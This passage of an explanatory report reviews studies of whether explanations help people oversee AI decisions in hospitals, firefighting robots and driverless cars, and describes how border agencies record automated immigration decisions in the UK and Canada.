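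The list comes from a variant of the Shapley value that also gives pairs of factors their own share, so a doctor can see when two measurements matter more together than separately. He and his colleagues then had three specialists review the explanations, and engineers turned the specialists' objections into constraints. One patient's insulin before lunch had fallen from 6 units to 3, and his glucose after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. In the original explanation, this combination was a reason for a lower dose, which makes no medical sense, and the constraints changed it to a reason for a higher one. Specialists judged 74.3% of the items in the final version fully correct, up from 52.5%.

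But the constraints change only the explanation, not the program that chooses the dose. If that program did treat the rise in glucose as a reason to give less insulin, the final list hides a mistake that the original list showed. The specialists rated only how plausible the list was. Replaying such cases with the glucose reading altered would show which list describes the program correctly.

Eight clinicians tried the adviser on 40 past cases. They chose doses unaided, then with the recommended dose, then with the dose and its explanation, with at least a week between rounds. Their average distance from a specialist panel's dose fell from 1.14 units to 1.01 and then to 0.89. The second drop could be due to chance, and some of it may reflect practice, because everyone worked through the same cases in the same order. Confidence rose from 7.18 out of 10 to 7.79 and then 8.49. In a further ten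 cases, He and colleagues secretly replaced the explanations with faulty ones, made by shuffling the factors. The benefit, which they scored by combining accuracy with confidence, shrank or reversed, especially among junior clinicians, so the explanations evidently influenced people even when they were faulty.

### A model with a deliberate bias

The largest of these experiments tested whether explanations keep clinicians from being misled by a bad model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each reviewed descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They judged two cases without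 AI and six with it. In three of those six, the AI's predictions came from an ordinary model, and in the other three from a systematically biased one. About half the clinicians also saw an image-based explanation.

Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows their accuracy with it.

| | Prediction alone | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
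| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

One bias made the model diagnose heart failure in overweight people. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reports that the explanation highlighted body fat as the basis for the decision, so it was faithful in this respect and gave the clinician a good reason to reject the diagnosis. Yet across the biased cases, explanations recovered only about two of the eleven points that clinicians had lost. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Sarah Jabbour says that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. Here the clinician had to recognize that body fat should not have mattered.

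This result is uncertain. The 95% range for the effect of explanations in the biased cases runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so they might have undone more than half the damage or added to it. If the averages are right, explanations helped by one or two points whether or not the model was sound, which makes them slightly useful in general but a poor safeguard against bias. Even so, they would increase the amount of bias a hospital could tolerate. On these averages, clinicians would do worse with the AI than without it once the model misjudged more than 20% of patients in this way, or more than 33% if it came with explanations.

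### Prescribing in intensive care

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) measured how much advice changed doctors' prescriptions for sepsis. It did not score the prescriptions, because nobody knows the best dose for many patients. In the study, 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for 16 patients presented on a computer. Depending on the patient, the doctors saw no advice, other doctors' doses, an AI's recommended doses, or the AI's doses with a list of the patient measurements that had most influenced its recommendation.

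The AI's recommendation alone shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml an hour from what unadvised doctors prescribed, compared with 85 ml when it came with an explanation. The shift in vasopressor prescriptions was the same with or without the explanation. Doctors' opinions of the explanations were also unrelated to how closely they followed the advice, which is another reason to distrust favourable ratings from staff.

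Some of the doctors said that the listed measurements seemed physiologically implausible. Nagendran and colleagues see a dilemma in this. A program may be useful because it finds patterns that doctors have missed, but an accurate explanation of such a pattern will look wrong to them. If designers make the explanation more familiar, as at Zhongshan, they risk making it less accurate.

The same group at Imperial College London then moved the task into a simulated ward, with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, report on 38 doctors who each treated six patients. The doctors chose doses, saw a recommendation and then chose again. The researchers had invented the recommendations and made two of the six unsafe, with extreme over- or underdoses.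 All came with four explanations:

- how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives
- how the dose would change the predicted risk of death
- the five most influential measurements
- the three most influential past cases.

Eye-tracking glasses recorded where 19 of the doctors looked. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, counted an average of 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) on the AI's screen when its advice was unsafe, compared with 704 when it was safe. Almost all the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Each explanation drew an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but the experiment was too small to confirm that difference. The doctors did not look back at the monitor and the chart more often after unsafe advice. They may have seen that the AI's number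 was far from the one they had just chosen. If so, deciding first protected them more than any of the four explanations did.

Other explanations might do more to get people to check the evidence. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, a study of chest X-ray reading, reports that verifiable explanations had this effect.

### Would doctors have stopped the machine?

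Festor and colleagues also asked the doctors whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically, which is closer to supervising a system that acts on its own. The doctors said they would stop 83% of unsafe doses, or 92% counting cases where they asked for a senior opinion. They said they would also stop 29% of safe doses.

Suppose an automatic system gives 1,000 doses, ten of them unsafe. At the same rates, doctors would stop about eight of the unsafe doses and 287 of the safe ones. They would have to work out nearly 300 doses themselves, and about two unsafe doses would still reach patients. An explanation that reassured doctors about safe doses could save much of that work, as long as it did not also reassure them about unsafe ones.

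Festor and colleagues could not test this, because every recommendation came with explanations. The experiment probably also overstates how well doctors would catch mistakes on a real ward. The unsafe doses were extreme, a third of the recommendations were unsafe, and the doctors had no time pressure and had just examined the patient. A nurse supervising several pumps has none of these advantages. Other people can also influence the decision. In one unsafe case per doctor, the nurse in the experiment followed a script and tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. Two junior doctors who had decided to stop the dose then let it go ahead.

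### Trials with language models

More recent trials have tested explanations written by language models, and one seems to contradict the earlier results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases with scans. One group worked alone. The others saw one of three forms of output from GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced.

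| | Diagnosis with little or no explanation | Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first diagnosis) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over working alone | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Radiologists gave the AI's diagnosis when it and its explanation were wrong | 31% | 80% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning scored 7.2 points higher than those who saw only the diagnosis, and Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct errors. The figures support a weaker conclusion, because the model also got one more case out of 20 right when asked for its reasoning, which could account for several of the 7.2 points. When the researchers kept only the cases in which every version of the AI was equally right or wrong, the advantage of step-by-step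 reasoning was no longer significant. The advantage remained in a separate analysis that adjusted for the AI's mistakes, so part of the benefit may be real. But radiologists ended up with the AI's wrong diagnosis about as often with the reasoning as without it.

Other results for images resemble those of Jabbour and colleagues. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, covers an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% when a heatmap was added to the prediction. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. Favourable results can also come from a study's design. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*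 describes an experiment in which all the diagnostic advice was correct, so anything that made people agree with it more would have made them more accurate.

Citations are a different kind of support because a doctor can read the source and judge whether it supports the answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested citations with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. The physicians answered multiple-choice questions, saw an AI's answer with its sources, rated whether each source supported that answer, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

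The harm occurred mostly when a citation looked convincing. When physicians had first answered correctly and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they judged that no source supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. Wrong answers that seem supported are dangerous because trusting a supported answer is usually sensible. The AI was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found a supporting source and on 65.8% of the rest.

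These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign convincing citations at random. A physician who was already wavering may have judged a source more generously. No group saw the AI's answers without citations, so the experiment cannot show how much of the accuracy gain came from the citations.

Experience seems to help people resist wrong advice in some tasks. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes an experiment by Xu and colleagues on skin conditions. In that experiment, explanations increased automation bias among lay people, while experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better. But Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10% disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem.

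### Improving on bad advice

Doctors can also respond to advice without fully accepting or rejecting it. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical-care physicians difficult sepsis cases and advice that was often poor. The physicians saw either one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or up to three options to avoid. A panel of five specialists had already rated every possible treatment.

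Physicians chose one of the best treatments in 47.1% of decisions without AI and 56.3% with a single recommendation, a difference that could be due to chance. If they had always followed the recommendation, they would have done so in only 31.8%. When the advice was poor, they often chose a plan one step away from it, such as keeping the recommended fluid but changing the vasopressor. These plans were much more likely to be among the best than plans further away. Some physicians wrote that the advice had made them think again about the patient. A record that lists each recommendation only as "accepted" or "rejected" would not show this effect.

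Physicians did no better with the less direct displays. Those who saw options to consider chose one of the best treatments in 47.9% of decisions. Those who saw options to avoid did so in 42.9%, significantly less often than those given a single recommendation, and they even avoided good treatments that the AI listed as bad. This counts against the idea that withholding a single recommendation makes people think harder, although the displays did not show the evidence for and against each option, which Tim Miller proposes doing. The experiment also did not compare advice with and without an explanation, so it shows that doctors can overcome poor advice but not whether explanations help them do it.

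### From written cases to the ward

Most of these experiments used written cases or examination questions, and the simulated ward had no other patients competing for staff attention. The Zhongshan adviser is in clinical use, but He and colleagues tested its explanations on past records, so they did not measure their effect on patients. None of the experiments separated the effect of an explanation from that of an alert on a working ward.

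To measure the effect of explanations, a hospital would have to randomly send some alerts with reasons and others without. It could not judge the result by response rates alone. Suppose ten of every 100 sepsis alerts concern patients who have sepsis, and adding reasons raises the share nurses answer within an hour from 40% to 55%. If the increase is the same for true and false alarms, nurses see one or two more patients with sepsis within that hour and answer 13 or 14 more false alarms. If the reasons help nurses tell the two apart, they might answer more true alarms without answering more alarms in total. The hospital therefore has to count responses to true and false alarms separately and follow up the patients whose alerts nobody answered.

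### Reasons or proof of performance

*AI agents in Alzheimer's disease management* makes the common argument that doctors need explanations because they are reluctant to rely on a system whose reasoning they cannot see, particularly when a decision has serious medical or legal consequences. The paper says they don't need every step of the calculation, but they need a justification that fits accepted medical reasoning, as they would from a colleague.

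A stronger argument is that staff have information the software lacks. If an alert gives a heart rate of 190 as its reason and the nurse can see that a sensor has come loose, she can dismiss the alert in seconds. This works when the reason is a fact she can check at the bedside, but less well when it is a heatmap or a list of factors that someone has adjusted to look medically sensible.

The opposing view is that hospitals should ask for proof that a system works. Doctors prescribe some drugs without fully understanding how they work, because trials have shown that patients do better on them. A hospital could likewise test software together with the staff who will use it. Sivaraman and colleagues' results support testing the two together, since physicians did far better than the advice they received.

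But good average performance can hide failures in particular groups. Before their experiment, Sivaraman and colleagues evaluated the same sepsis model on the records of 6,928 patients. Overall, its recommendations had a higher estimated value than the treatments doctors had given. That advantage disappeared among patients with abnormal results in many organ systems, a statistically significant drop compared with other patients. Evaluation on past records can also miss harm. Festor and colleagues cite an alert for acute kidney injury that performed well on past data but worsened outcomes in use.

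Neither problem gives reason to expect that an explanation at the bedside would help. An analysis by type of patient exposed the sepsis model's weakness, and only use in practice revealed the harm from the kidney alert. *AI agents in Alzheimer's disease management* cites a review that proposes a compromise in which low-risk screening can do without explanations if it is accurate, while high-risk treatment requires a full justification. But in intensive care, where the risks are high, listing the influential measurements made no clear difference to what doctors prescribed.

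A hospital should therefore ask first for results from prospective use, broken down by type of patient, and treat explanations as a supplement. Explanations may also be more useful before a system reaches the ward. A clinician who sees a patch of fat highlighted on one X-ray can easily overlook what it means, but an engineer who sees the same pattern in hundreds of overweight patients is much more likely to find the bias, and can correct the model before anyone relies on it.

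## What do fire crews need from autonomous systems, and what has been tested?

At a fire, the incident commander may have only a minute to decide, whereas the doctors in the hospital experiments could usually stop and reconsider. Smoke may also hide whatever a robot or drone is reporting. Crews also have to guess what machines belonging to others, such as driverless taxis, will do next.

### Systems in use and on trial

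Few of the systems that fire services use or test act without a person.

| System | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Wildfire cameras | Scans images for smoke and raises an alert | A dispatcher or analyst checks the image |
| Search and mapping drones | Flies a route and may mark possible victims | A pilot supervises and can take over |
| Drone swarms | Coordinates many drones at once | An operator supervises the group |
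| Ground robots | Very little, because most are remote-controlled | An operator drives |
| Flashover prediction | Estimates whether a room is about to ignite | The commander decides whether to withdraw the crew |
| Firefighting aircraft (on trial) | Flies to a fire and drops water | An operator sets the mission |

Rotterdam's fire service sends remote-controlled robots into buildings that are too dangerous for people. *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2024) reports that such robots carry thermal cameras, laser scanners and a hose, and that operators would like them to do more of the driving themselves.

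The behaviour of a swarm is harder to explain than that of a single drone. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) describes swarms as groups in which each drone follows fairly simple local rules and complex behaviour emerges from the group. One drone may have turned left because its neighbour did, but that explanation doesn't help an operator who wants to know whether the swarm has searched the east wing. The operator needs an account of the group's progress, including the places it has not covered.

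The systems also differ in how easily a person can check them. A dispatcher can look at the image behind a smoke alert, but a commander has no such image to check a prediction of flashover, the moment when nearly everything in a room catches fire at once. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has trained flashover prediction models on simulated fires, using temperatures from heat detectors. These detectors typically stop working at about 150 °C, far below the temperatures at which flashover occurs, so the models have to infer the rest. Each warning should show the commander whether it is based on a live reading or on an estimate made after the detector failed.

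The experiments described below involved ground robots, so they cannot show whether explanations help with smoke alerts, flashover warnings or aircraft.

### How experienced commanders decide

In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about difficult incidents. The commanders seldom reported comparing options. Instead, according to Klein's recognition-primed decision model, a commander recognises the situation as a familiar type, so she knows which cues matter, what to expect, what she can achieve and what usually works. She imagines carrying out the usual action, and if she foresees a problem, she adjusts the plan or considers another. If events don't match her expectations, she reconsiders what type of situation it is.

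In one of Klein's best-known cases, a lieutenant's crew was spraying water on what seemed to be a kitchen fire. The fire did not respond as he expected, and the living room was hotter and quieter than it should have been. He ordered everyone out, and soon afterwards the floor collapsed. The main fire was in a basement he had not known about.

If the model is right, an explanation should name a cue that the commander can check, because she uses cues to recognise a situation. It should also give the machine's next move, so that she can notice when something else happens. For example, "Robot backing out to the stairs, door ahead at 300 °C" does both. Commanders under pressure rarely compare options, so a list of scores for five possible routes would suit them less well.

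But the model describes how people decide and does not prove that such messages improve their decisions. Recognition also depends on having seen similar fires, so a commander may misread an unfamiliar one, such as a fire in a large battery store. A short message that fits her first impression could then make her more confident in a mistake. The lieutenant got his crew out because he noticed what did not fit, so a machine should report readings that conflict with the apparent situation as well as those that support its plan.

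### A robot that hands over moral decisions

Some decisions at a fire require weighing one person's safety against another's, such as whether to send a firefighter into an unstable building to rescue an injured victim. Verhagen and colleagues propose that a robot should identify such decisions and pass them to its operator, make the rest itself, and explain how it divided them. The operator can take any decision back from the robot.

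Their 2024 paper reports a 90-minute online discussion among five academics, not a test with a robot. The five discussed how to measure meaningful human control, which requires that people can understand and influence what a machine does and answer for the result. All five thought an overloaded operator who misses a decision lacks such control. Two thought missed interventions matter much more than unnecessary ones. That may be right as a test of control, but at a fire an unnecessary intervention also takes the operator's attention from something else.

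*Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025) later reported the experiment. The researchers recruited the 72 participants from the university and their personal contacts, without requiring them to be firefighters. Each participant supervised two simulated robots, one after the other, as they searched 14 offices for victims. Verhagen's doctoral thesis, *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (2026), gives the details.

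Firefighters in Rotterdam first named the features that matter in each type of decision. Then 54 people rated how morally sensitive various situations were, and the researchers fitted formulas to the ratings. For sending in a firefighter to rescue a victim, the predicted sensitivity is

*M* = 6.47 − 0.050*R* − 1.91*T* − 0.48*D*,

where *R* is the number of minutes the building can burn before it collapses, *T* is 1 if the temperature is below the safety limit and 0 if it is above, and *D* is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire and 0 if not.

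One robot handed decisions that scored above 3.5 to the operator, and the other handed over only those above 5.0. If the building is too hot and the victim is far from the source, the score is 3.97 with 50 minutes left, so the first robot asks the operator and the second decides for itself. With 20 minutes left, the score is 5.47 and both robots ask. The formula predicts how sensitive people will find a decision, but it doesn't show which choice is right. It also gives a lower score when the victim is close to the source, which a commander might question.

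Every participant saw the situation, the options, the predicted sensitivity and who would decide. One group saw only this information. A second group also saw how much each feature had contributed to the score, calculated with Shapley values. A third group saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option.

People who saw the consequences overrode the robot's division of decisions more often than the other two groups, mainly by taking decisions back. With the more autonomous robot, they did so more often as sensitivity rose above about 4.1, while the other groups showed no such trend. This fits Klein's account of commanders imagining how an action will turn out, although these participants were not commanders. The overall association between explanation and behaviour was weak (0.086 on a scale from 0 to 1).

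In an experiment by Verhagen and colleagues, people took back more decisions from a robot when it explained the consequences. The researchers conclude that such explanations lead people to take on more moral responsibility, but the experiment doesn't show that people decided better. Most participants rescued every victim whichever explanation they saw, and the explanations had no detectable effect on trust or on the overall score for meaningful human control. The researchers wrote the consequences by hand, knowing how the simulation worked. A robot in a real building would have to predict them, and a confident but wrong prediction could mislead the operator about the decisions that matter most.

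A less prominent result is more worrying for supervision. The first robot handed over 71% of decisions and the second only 19%, yet just 38 of the 72 participants noticed a difference. Of those 38, 22 preferred the robot that handed over more. The researchers had decided that a person should make any decision scoring above 4.2, because the people who rated the situations became uncomfortable with a machine deciding beyond that point. When the more autonomous robot kept decisions that scored between 4.2 and 5.0, participants took back only about 27% of them on average. Operators who are allowed to intervene evidently do not always do so, and a fire service that wants people to make these decisions would do better to have the robot hand them over.

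### A robot that proposes where to go

Verhagen then built TEAMS, a system for a small real robot, after discussions with firefighters. They wanted help with driving but preferred to keep active control. The operator marks doors, victims and obstacles on a map. The software scores nearby locations using 22 rules drawn from the firefighters' knowledge, such as favouring a place that is quick to reach and close to both a door and a victim. It proposes three destinations, shows the factors behind them on a chart, and drives to the one the operator picks.

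Four people without firefighting expertise tried TEAMS and ordinary remote control in a mock building made of boxes, with the camera image blurred to imitate smoke. Each attempt lasted up to 15 minutes.

| Median result | Remote control | TEAMS |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 3 | 0.5 |
| Rooms explored | 87.5% | 37.5% |
| Victims found | 75% | 33% |

The participants appreciated TEAMS and were frustrated with remote control, but they found fewer than half as many victims when using TEAMS. Four people are too few to establish a difference, and practice might close the gap. Two of the four said they had hardly used the chart that explained the proposals.

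Another 26 people without firefighting expertise watched recordings of both systems and, unlike the four who had driven, preferred remote control. They rated TEAMS as more work than remote control (50 against 39 out of 100) and less usable (47 against 65). They probably couldn't tell how hard driving was from watching someone else do it. An expert who had operated firefighting robots watched the same recordings and agreed with the four who had driven. He wanted the option of full manual control at times, and he preferred to identify victims himself because image recognition works poorly in smoke. He also suggested adapting the rules to the task, since a crew may sometimes want a quick map of the whole building before attending to victims.

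Neither comparison isolates the effect of the explanations, because TEAMS changed the driving and the display together. Firefighters helped design both of Verhagen's experiments, but only this expert is known to have both operated firefighting robots and assessed the results. Neither experiment took place at a real fire, and the drone study by Agrawal and Cleland-Huang also used simulated missions, so these studies provide no field evidence that explanations help a crew supervise a robot or drone.

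### Plans for swarms and for measuring trust

Two research programmes aim to fill parts of this gap. The University of Southampton's *eXplainable Human-swarm Systems* project aims to build software that assesses how critical a situation is and selects what to show the operator, how, when and why. This could spare an operator supervising dozens of drones from reading dozens of messages. The danger is that software that fails to detect an emergency will also fail to display it, as with the drone's high-confidence false detection in Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's study.

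Longo argues more broadly that an operator never sees the scene directly, because software has already filtered, combined and ranked the information. He warns that if rescue depends on being visible to the system, the response will miss needs that are hard to measure. His report reviews the literature and contains no experiment. One remedy is to tell operators what the system could not see, such as the window hidden by smoke in the earlier example.

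In the Austrian project EASIER, researchers in Graz worked with the city's fire brigade and the equipment maker Rosenbauer. *Enabling and Assessing Trust when Cooperating with Robots in Disaster Response (EASIER)* (Frering, Eder et al., 2022) describes a robot with an arm that can clear debris and turn valves. The robot would switch between remote control and partial autonomy based on its predicted reliability, and explain each switch. The researchers planned to test it with experienced rescue operators, using faulty sensors and different obstacle layouts. They planned to estimate trust and mental effort from signs such as gaze and reaction time, because a questionnaire would interrupt the work.

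Their paper gives no results from firefighters. It mentions an earlier study on a research robot in which explanations of planning errors improved trust and task performance. The faulty-sensor tests would be more informative than the others, provided the researchers check whether trust falls when the sensors fail.

### Machines that crews do not operate

Driverless taxis provide evidence from real emergencies, but the firefighters who encounter them don't supervise them. A firefighter who encounters one has no display and usually no training on that model, yet still has to predict whether it will stop, move aside or drive over a hose.

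In 2023, San Francisco's fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, complained of five incidents with driverless cars in a single week (KALW, 2023). Cars had driven through emergency tape and blocked firehouse driveways, and some fire engines had to reverse and take another road. She pointed out that a fire can double in size in a minute. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has since identified a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with responders, including failures to react to flares, smoke and traffic cones.

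In FOX 7 Austin's *Austin first responders raise concerns about self-driving vehicles*, officials describe a Waymo self-driving car that stopped in the street and blocked an ambulance after a mass shooting, and say the cars do not understand hand signals. An Austin police lieutenant told PERF, a US police research group, that when officers close a street, the cars freeze until they work out what is happening. A firefighter looking at a stopped car cannot tell whether it is waiting for instructions or about to pull away.

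Cities and companies have tried to reduce the need for prediction. Austin asks companies to keep their cars at least 1,000 feet from a major incident for an hour or more, and Waymo says its rules for significant events now match or exceed this. This works only if the company receives the request before its cars reach the scene. Responders can also call the company, but Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse*, drawing on a report by *WIRED*, describes one San Francisco call that took 53 minutes to reach a representative.

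Training is the remaining option. Waymo gives responders demonstrations in the cities where it operates. The trade publication FireRescue1 reports that the company has also launched a free online course with an association of state highway-safety offices. Austin's fire service offered to set up hose lines and hand signals so that Waymo could practise with its crews. Battalion Chief Matt Holmes said the company had not taken up the offer, while Waymo says it incorporates feedback from local partners. Joint practice would show engineers what the cars misread, and crews would learn what the cars do next.

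These accounts show that the problem is real but not how common it is, because nobody reports the encounters that go smoothly. A survey could help. In November 2026, FireRescue1's *Survey asks fire, EMS and police* (2026) and Police1's *Survey asks police, fire and EMS* carried an appeal from Linda Lim, a doctoral researcher at UC Berkeley, for responders across the United States to describe their encounters with driverless vehicles. The appeal gives no results. Responders who have never encountered a driverless vehicle may also take part, which should make the answers more balanced, but those with a bad experience may still be the most likely to reply. Designers would learn most from answers that describe what the responder expected the car to do and what it did, because a signal on the car would have to explain the difference.

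## How are automated decisions explained and recorded at borders?

Unlike a firefighter who encounters a driverless taxi, a border officer usually has a display to consult. The traveller or visa applicant does not, and the authority may not want them to see what the officer sees. Border agencies use three main kinds of system, which differ in how much an officer can check for herself.

| | What the officer sees | What reason she gets | What she can check at once |
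|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance towers and drones | An alert, a camera image and a label such as "person" | The image | Whether the label fits the image |
| Face recognition | A live photograph, the passport photograph and a result | A failed match | Whether the faces look alike |
| Tools that sort travellers or cases | A name with a warning or a proposed action | Anything from a stated ground to nothing | The person's file, if it is accurate |

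### Towers and passport gates

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) has towers near the Mexican border that scan the ground with radar, point a camera at whatever moves and label it as a person, a vehicle or an animal. An agent who receives an alert can check the label against the picture within seconds, so she hardly needs a written explanation. But if the software mistakes a crouching person for an animal and sends no alert, the agent has nothing to check. An investigator could find the mistake only if CBP had also kept the footage from periods without alerts.

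At an automated passport gate, software compares a live photograph with the one stored in the passport and refers the traveller to an officer if the match is too weak. The officer can compare the faces herself, but people, including trained passport officers, are poor at matching strangers' faces. She cannot tell from the failed match whether the cause was an impostor, a bad camera angle or an old photograph.

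To settle a dispute later, an investigator would need the same two photographs, the same version of the software and the same required score. Privacy rules may require the photographs to be deleted before then. CBP deletes its photographs of US citizens within 12 hours, but sends those of most foreign visitors to a database that can hold them for up to 75 years. A citizen who complains about a false mismatch a week later may have less evidence than a tourist. The EU's Entry/Exit System, which began operating in October 2025, generally keeps the facial images of short-stay visitors for three years. An officer who refuses someone entry also records the legal ground, such as a missing visa, as a code from a standard list, but the code does not show what results the officer saw from any software.

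Governments publish some general information about their systems. The US Department of Homeland Security lists its uses of AI in an inventory, and Canada publishes algorithmic impact assessments. British guidance, *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS*, calls for a public record of any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public. People can learn from such documents that a tool exists and what it is for, but not why it picked out a particular person.

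### The Home Office's tool for choosing cases

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, uses a program called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to suggest which cases its staff should take next. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) includes the Home Office's account of how the program works in its *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling on a request for documents about it. Staff write "business rules" that include or exclude people who meet certain conditions. The program then lists the remaining cases in order of priority, with an action to consider for each, and a member of staff has to review each recommendation. The Home Office says it did not train the program on data, whereas the International Bar Association's *AI, digitalisation and the UK immigration system* calls it "AI-powered".

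The Home Office's *IPIC* (2023), a user guide for teams that deal with offenders and with people who must report to the authorities, sets out how a reviewer handles a suggested task. The reviewer sees a list of people that shows the nationality, gender and suggested task for each. She opens a case and reads the details that IPIC holds. She must also check the department's main casework records, especially the notes, before making one of three choices.

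| Choice | Reason required |
|---|---|
| Accept | None |
| Reject | At least one from a list, or a written explanation if none fits |
| Place on hold | One from a list, or a written explanation if none fits |

In *Automating the hostile environment*, the campaign group Privacy International objected that this design makes officials explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one. The guide confirms this, though it says a tick is usually enough. It describes further detail as desirable, but the box for it is marked optional. Privacy International adds that staff can change a rejection for longer than they can change an acceptance, and fears that officials with a backlog will approve recommendations because it is less work.

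It is plausible that the design makes officials accept more recommendations, but Privacy International's analysis does not show this, because it gives no acceptance rates. Ticking a box takes a few seconds, and an official who accepts a recommendation then has to book the action in another system, which may take longer. The Home Office also says it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for either choice.

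The effect on the record is clearer. The reasons for rejections can help the Home Office find and correct a bad rule, but the record doesn't distinguish wrong acceptances from right ones. Requiring a tick for acceptances too would make the effort of accepting and rejecting more equal, but a tick is weak evidence that anyone checked the file. Suppose two officials each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are unsuitable. The first reads every file and rejects 70, all of them unsuitable. The second reads nothing, rejects 70 at random and ticks a reason for each. Their totals are identical, but an auditor could tell them apart by reviewing 200 of each official's acceptances afresh. About six of the first official's would be unsuitable, compared with about 20 of the second's.

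The Home Office told the person who requested the documents that it checks a random sample of data from a feature or business rule every year. This check might expose a faulty rule, but the description includes no test of whether officials reviewed their cases properly.

The reviewer's other safeguard is the casework records, which may be wrong. Privacy International refers to thousands of cases in which people appeared with incorrect names, photographs or immigration status. The Home Office announced in *Transforming our caseworking system to improve outcomes for our users* (2025) that Atlas, one of the two casework databases named in the guide, had fully replaced the other. If IPIC takes a wrong status from Atlas, a reviewer who checks Atlas will see the same wrong status.

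Because IPIC works from written rules, it could easily give its reviewers a faithful explanation by listing the conditions that a person met. The review screens in the Home Office's published guide show personal details but no such list, although the Home Office blacked out parts of the guide.

The two sides also disagree about what the tool affects. Privacy International found references in training materials to bail conditions, returns, and the scheme that let EU citizens keep their right to live in the UK after Brexit. The Home Office replies that IPIC recommends only which case to progress, not whether to grant an application or bail, and the ICO accepted this. Both accounts could be accurate, because an official can make every decision herself while a rule determines whose case she opens first. Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration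 operations*, submitted to the ICO in August 2025, covers IPIC and a second tool used in electronic monitoring.

### Chinook and the missing spreadsheets

In 2018, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) introduced Chinook, a tool meant to help officers work through many visa and permit applications quickly. Chinook arranges information from the department's main database, the Global Case Management System, in a spreadsheet. It can also display risk indicators and hold the officer's working notes. Justice Ahmed of the Federal Court has noted that Chinook is not intended to assess evidence or make decisions, according to the International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*.

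The Logic's *Internal IRCC tool to speed processing of immigration applications raises concerns* reports that Canada's immigration department (IRCC) refused a woman named Ocran a study permit, partly because her family ties to Canada made it doubt that she would leave when the permit expired. Her lawyer called the decision "unintelligible". After she went to court, the government disclosed that an officer had used the tool, called Chinook, on her application.

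The department had also not kept the spreadsheet. According to CILA, an association of Canadian immigration lawyers, the department addressed the gap in a sworn statement, but the court dismissed her case on other grounds in 2022 without ruling on the issue.

In testimony to a parliamentary committee, published on openparliament.ca, the government said that nothing important is lost. It said the main database keeps officers' determinations, decision notes, grounds for refusal and letters, whether they work in Chinook, in the database itself or on paper. This can be true even though the spreadsheets are missing, because the department keeps an officer's conclusion and stated reasons but discards what was on her screen when she reached them.

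Applicants have argued before the Federal Court that judges cannot review a decision properly without the material that Chinook produced and the officer saw. In *Mehrara* (2024), Justice Battista disagreed. According to Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, he reasoned that judicial review examines the reasons an officer gave, whereas an officer's working notes are evidence of her thoughts, which are "only marginally relevant, if relevant at all". He also found that the spreadsheet only collects information from other sources and that the risk indicators were not relevant to the review the applicants had requested. According to CILA, however, he accepted that they had raised legitimate concerns about another tool, which could mine applicants' data for trends.

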